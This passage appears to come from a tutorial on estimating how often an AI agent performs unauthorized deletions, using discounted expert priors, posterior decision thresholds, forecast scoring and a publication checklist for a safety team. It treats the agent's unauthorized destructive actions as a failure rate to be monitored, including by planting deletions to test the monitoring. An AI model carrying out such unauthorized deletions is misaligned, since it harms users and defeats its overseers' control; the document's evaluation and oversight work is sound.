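The undiscounted prior gives the lowest of the three estimates after 18 failures and the highest after none. With no failures, its estimate is more than three times the one from the discounted prior.

When no failures have been observed, all the failures in the estimate are imaginary ones from the prior. The discount cuts these from 5 to 1 but reduces the total exposure only from 1.1 million sessions to 700,000, so the estimate falls. The Jeffreys prior has only half an imaginary failure, so its estimate is lower still.

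The team should therefore report both versions and use the higher one when it has seen no failures. The undiscounted prior gave only a 2% chance of a month without failures, so the team should also plant more unauthorized deletions to check that its monitoring still works.

### When does the discount change the decision?

The company will extend the release if the posterior mean is below 2.5 per 100,000. With a discount factor of D, the prior is worth 5/D failures in 500,000/D sessions. After 18 failures in 600,000 sessions, the posterior mean per 100,000 is

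(5/D + 18)/(5/D + 6).

This equals 2.5 when D = 2.5. With a smaller discount the agent passes, and with a larger one it fails.

| Discount factor | Prior | Mean after 18 failures | Chance that the rate is above 2.5 | Mean after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 in 500,000 | 2.09 | 17% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 2.5 in 250,000 | 2.41 | 41% | 0.29 |
| 2.5 | 2 in 200,000 | 2.50 | 47% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 2.71 | 61% | 0.14 |
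| 12 | 0.42 in 42,000 | 2.87 | 69% | 0.06 |

The calibration questions were consistent with discount factors from about 2 to 16, so the correct factor could be above or below 2.5. With the recorded factor of 5, the company should not extend the release. If the team could still choose the factor after seeing the count, it could justify either decision.

The choice between a discount factor of 1 and a factor of 5 would change the decision only if the agent had 17 to 22 failures. With 16 or fewer, it would pass under either factor, and with 23 or more, it would fail under either.

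A rule based only on the mean also leaves out a lot of uncertainty. Even with no discount, there is a 17% chance that the true rate is above the limit. If the company required 95% confidence that the rate was below 2.5, it would not extend the release at any discount in the table. After a month without failures, it would extend the release at all of them.

More data would eventually correct the undiscounted prior, but slowly. If every month brought another 18 failures in 600,000 sessions, its estimate would be 2.41 after two months and wouldn't pass 2.5 until the third.

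### Score the forecast against no change

The simplest competing forecast is that the new version will fail as often as the old one, at 2 per 100,000 sessions, which would mean 12 failures in the first month. The experts predicted 6 and there were 18, so the experts' forecast was too low by a factor of 3 and the no-change forecast by a factor of 1.5.

Williams and colleagues score a forecast rate p against K failures in N turns with the formula

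score = −[K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)]/N,

where a lower score is better. By this measure, the no-change forecast easily wins. The observed count is about 650 times as probable at the old rate as at the rate the experts expected.

But this formula leaves out the uncertainty in each forecast, so experts get no credit for stating it. The team can instead compare the probability of exactly 18 failures under each full prior. For the no-change forecast, the team uses a prior equivalent to 1.7 failures in 85,000 sessions, based on how much ChatGPT's failure rates changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

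| Forecast | Probability of exactly 18 failures |
|---|---|
| Experts, undiscounted | 0.26% |
| Experts, discounted | 0.89% |
| No change | 2.3% |

The discount improved the experts' forecast, but the no-change forecast still gave the result about 2.6 times as much probability as the discounted forecast did. The Jeffreys prior can't be compared this way because it doesn't predict a count. This is one result, and the experts' errors probably share a cause, so it doesn't show that the experts' forecasts are generally worse than the old rate. The team should also score the no-change forecast on the 20 calibration questions, using the old version's rates from the previous two weeks.

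The team also adds the main forecast to its experts' record. If failures continue at the same rate, the first 2 million sessions will contain about 60 failures, well above the pooled 90% interval of 6 to 39. The record would then be 11 hits out of 21, which would raise the discount factor for the next release from 4.7 to 5.3.

### What should the team publish?

Published elicitations often leave out the information readers need to check them. Soares and colleagues describe a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, the British body that assesses medical treatments. Twenty-three used some form of expert elicitation, for 173 parameters in total, but only four gave specific details of the method, such as the questionnaire.

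The safety team should publish:

- the exact questions, the counting rule and the share of planted failures that the monitoring caught
- every expert's first and revised forecasts, with their reasons and any stake in the release
- the prior before and after the discount, as equivalent failures and equivalent exposure (5 in 500,000 sessions and 1 in 100,000)
- the discount factor, the calibration results behind it, and the factor at which the decision would change
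- the observed failures and sessions, with the estimates from the experts' priors and the Jeffreys prior
- the scores for the experts and for the no-change forecast
- any departures from the recorded plan.

The individual forecasts matter because a pooled mean of 20 could come from six people who agree or from six who disagree widely. Readers can use the equivalent failures and exposure to redo the calculation quickly if they think a discount factor of 12 is more realistic.

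Boring and colleagues prefer to name the experts so that the public can hold them accountable, but allow them to remain anonymous in the published version. Anonymity is probably better for a small safety team, because staff may be reluctant to forecast many failures if their managers can see who did. Readers can check the calculation without knowing the experts' names.
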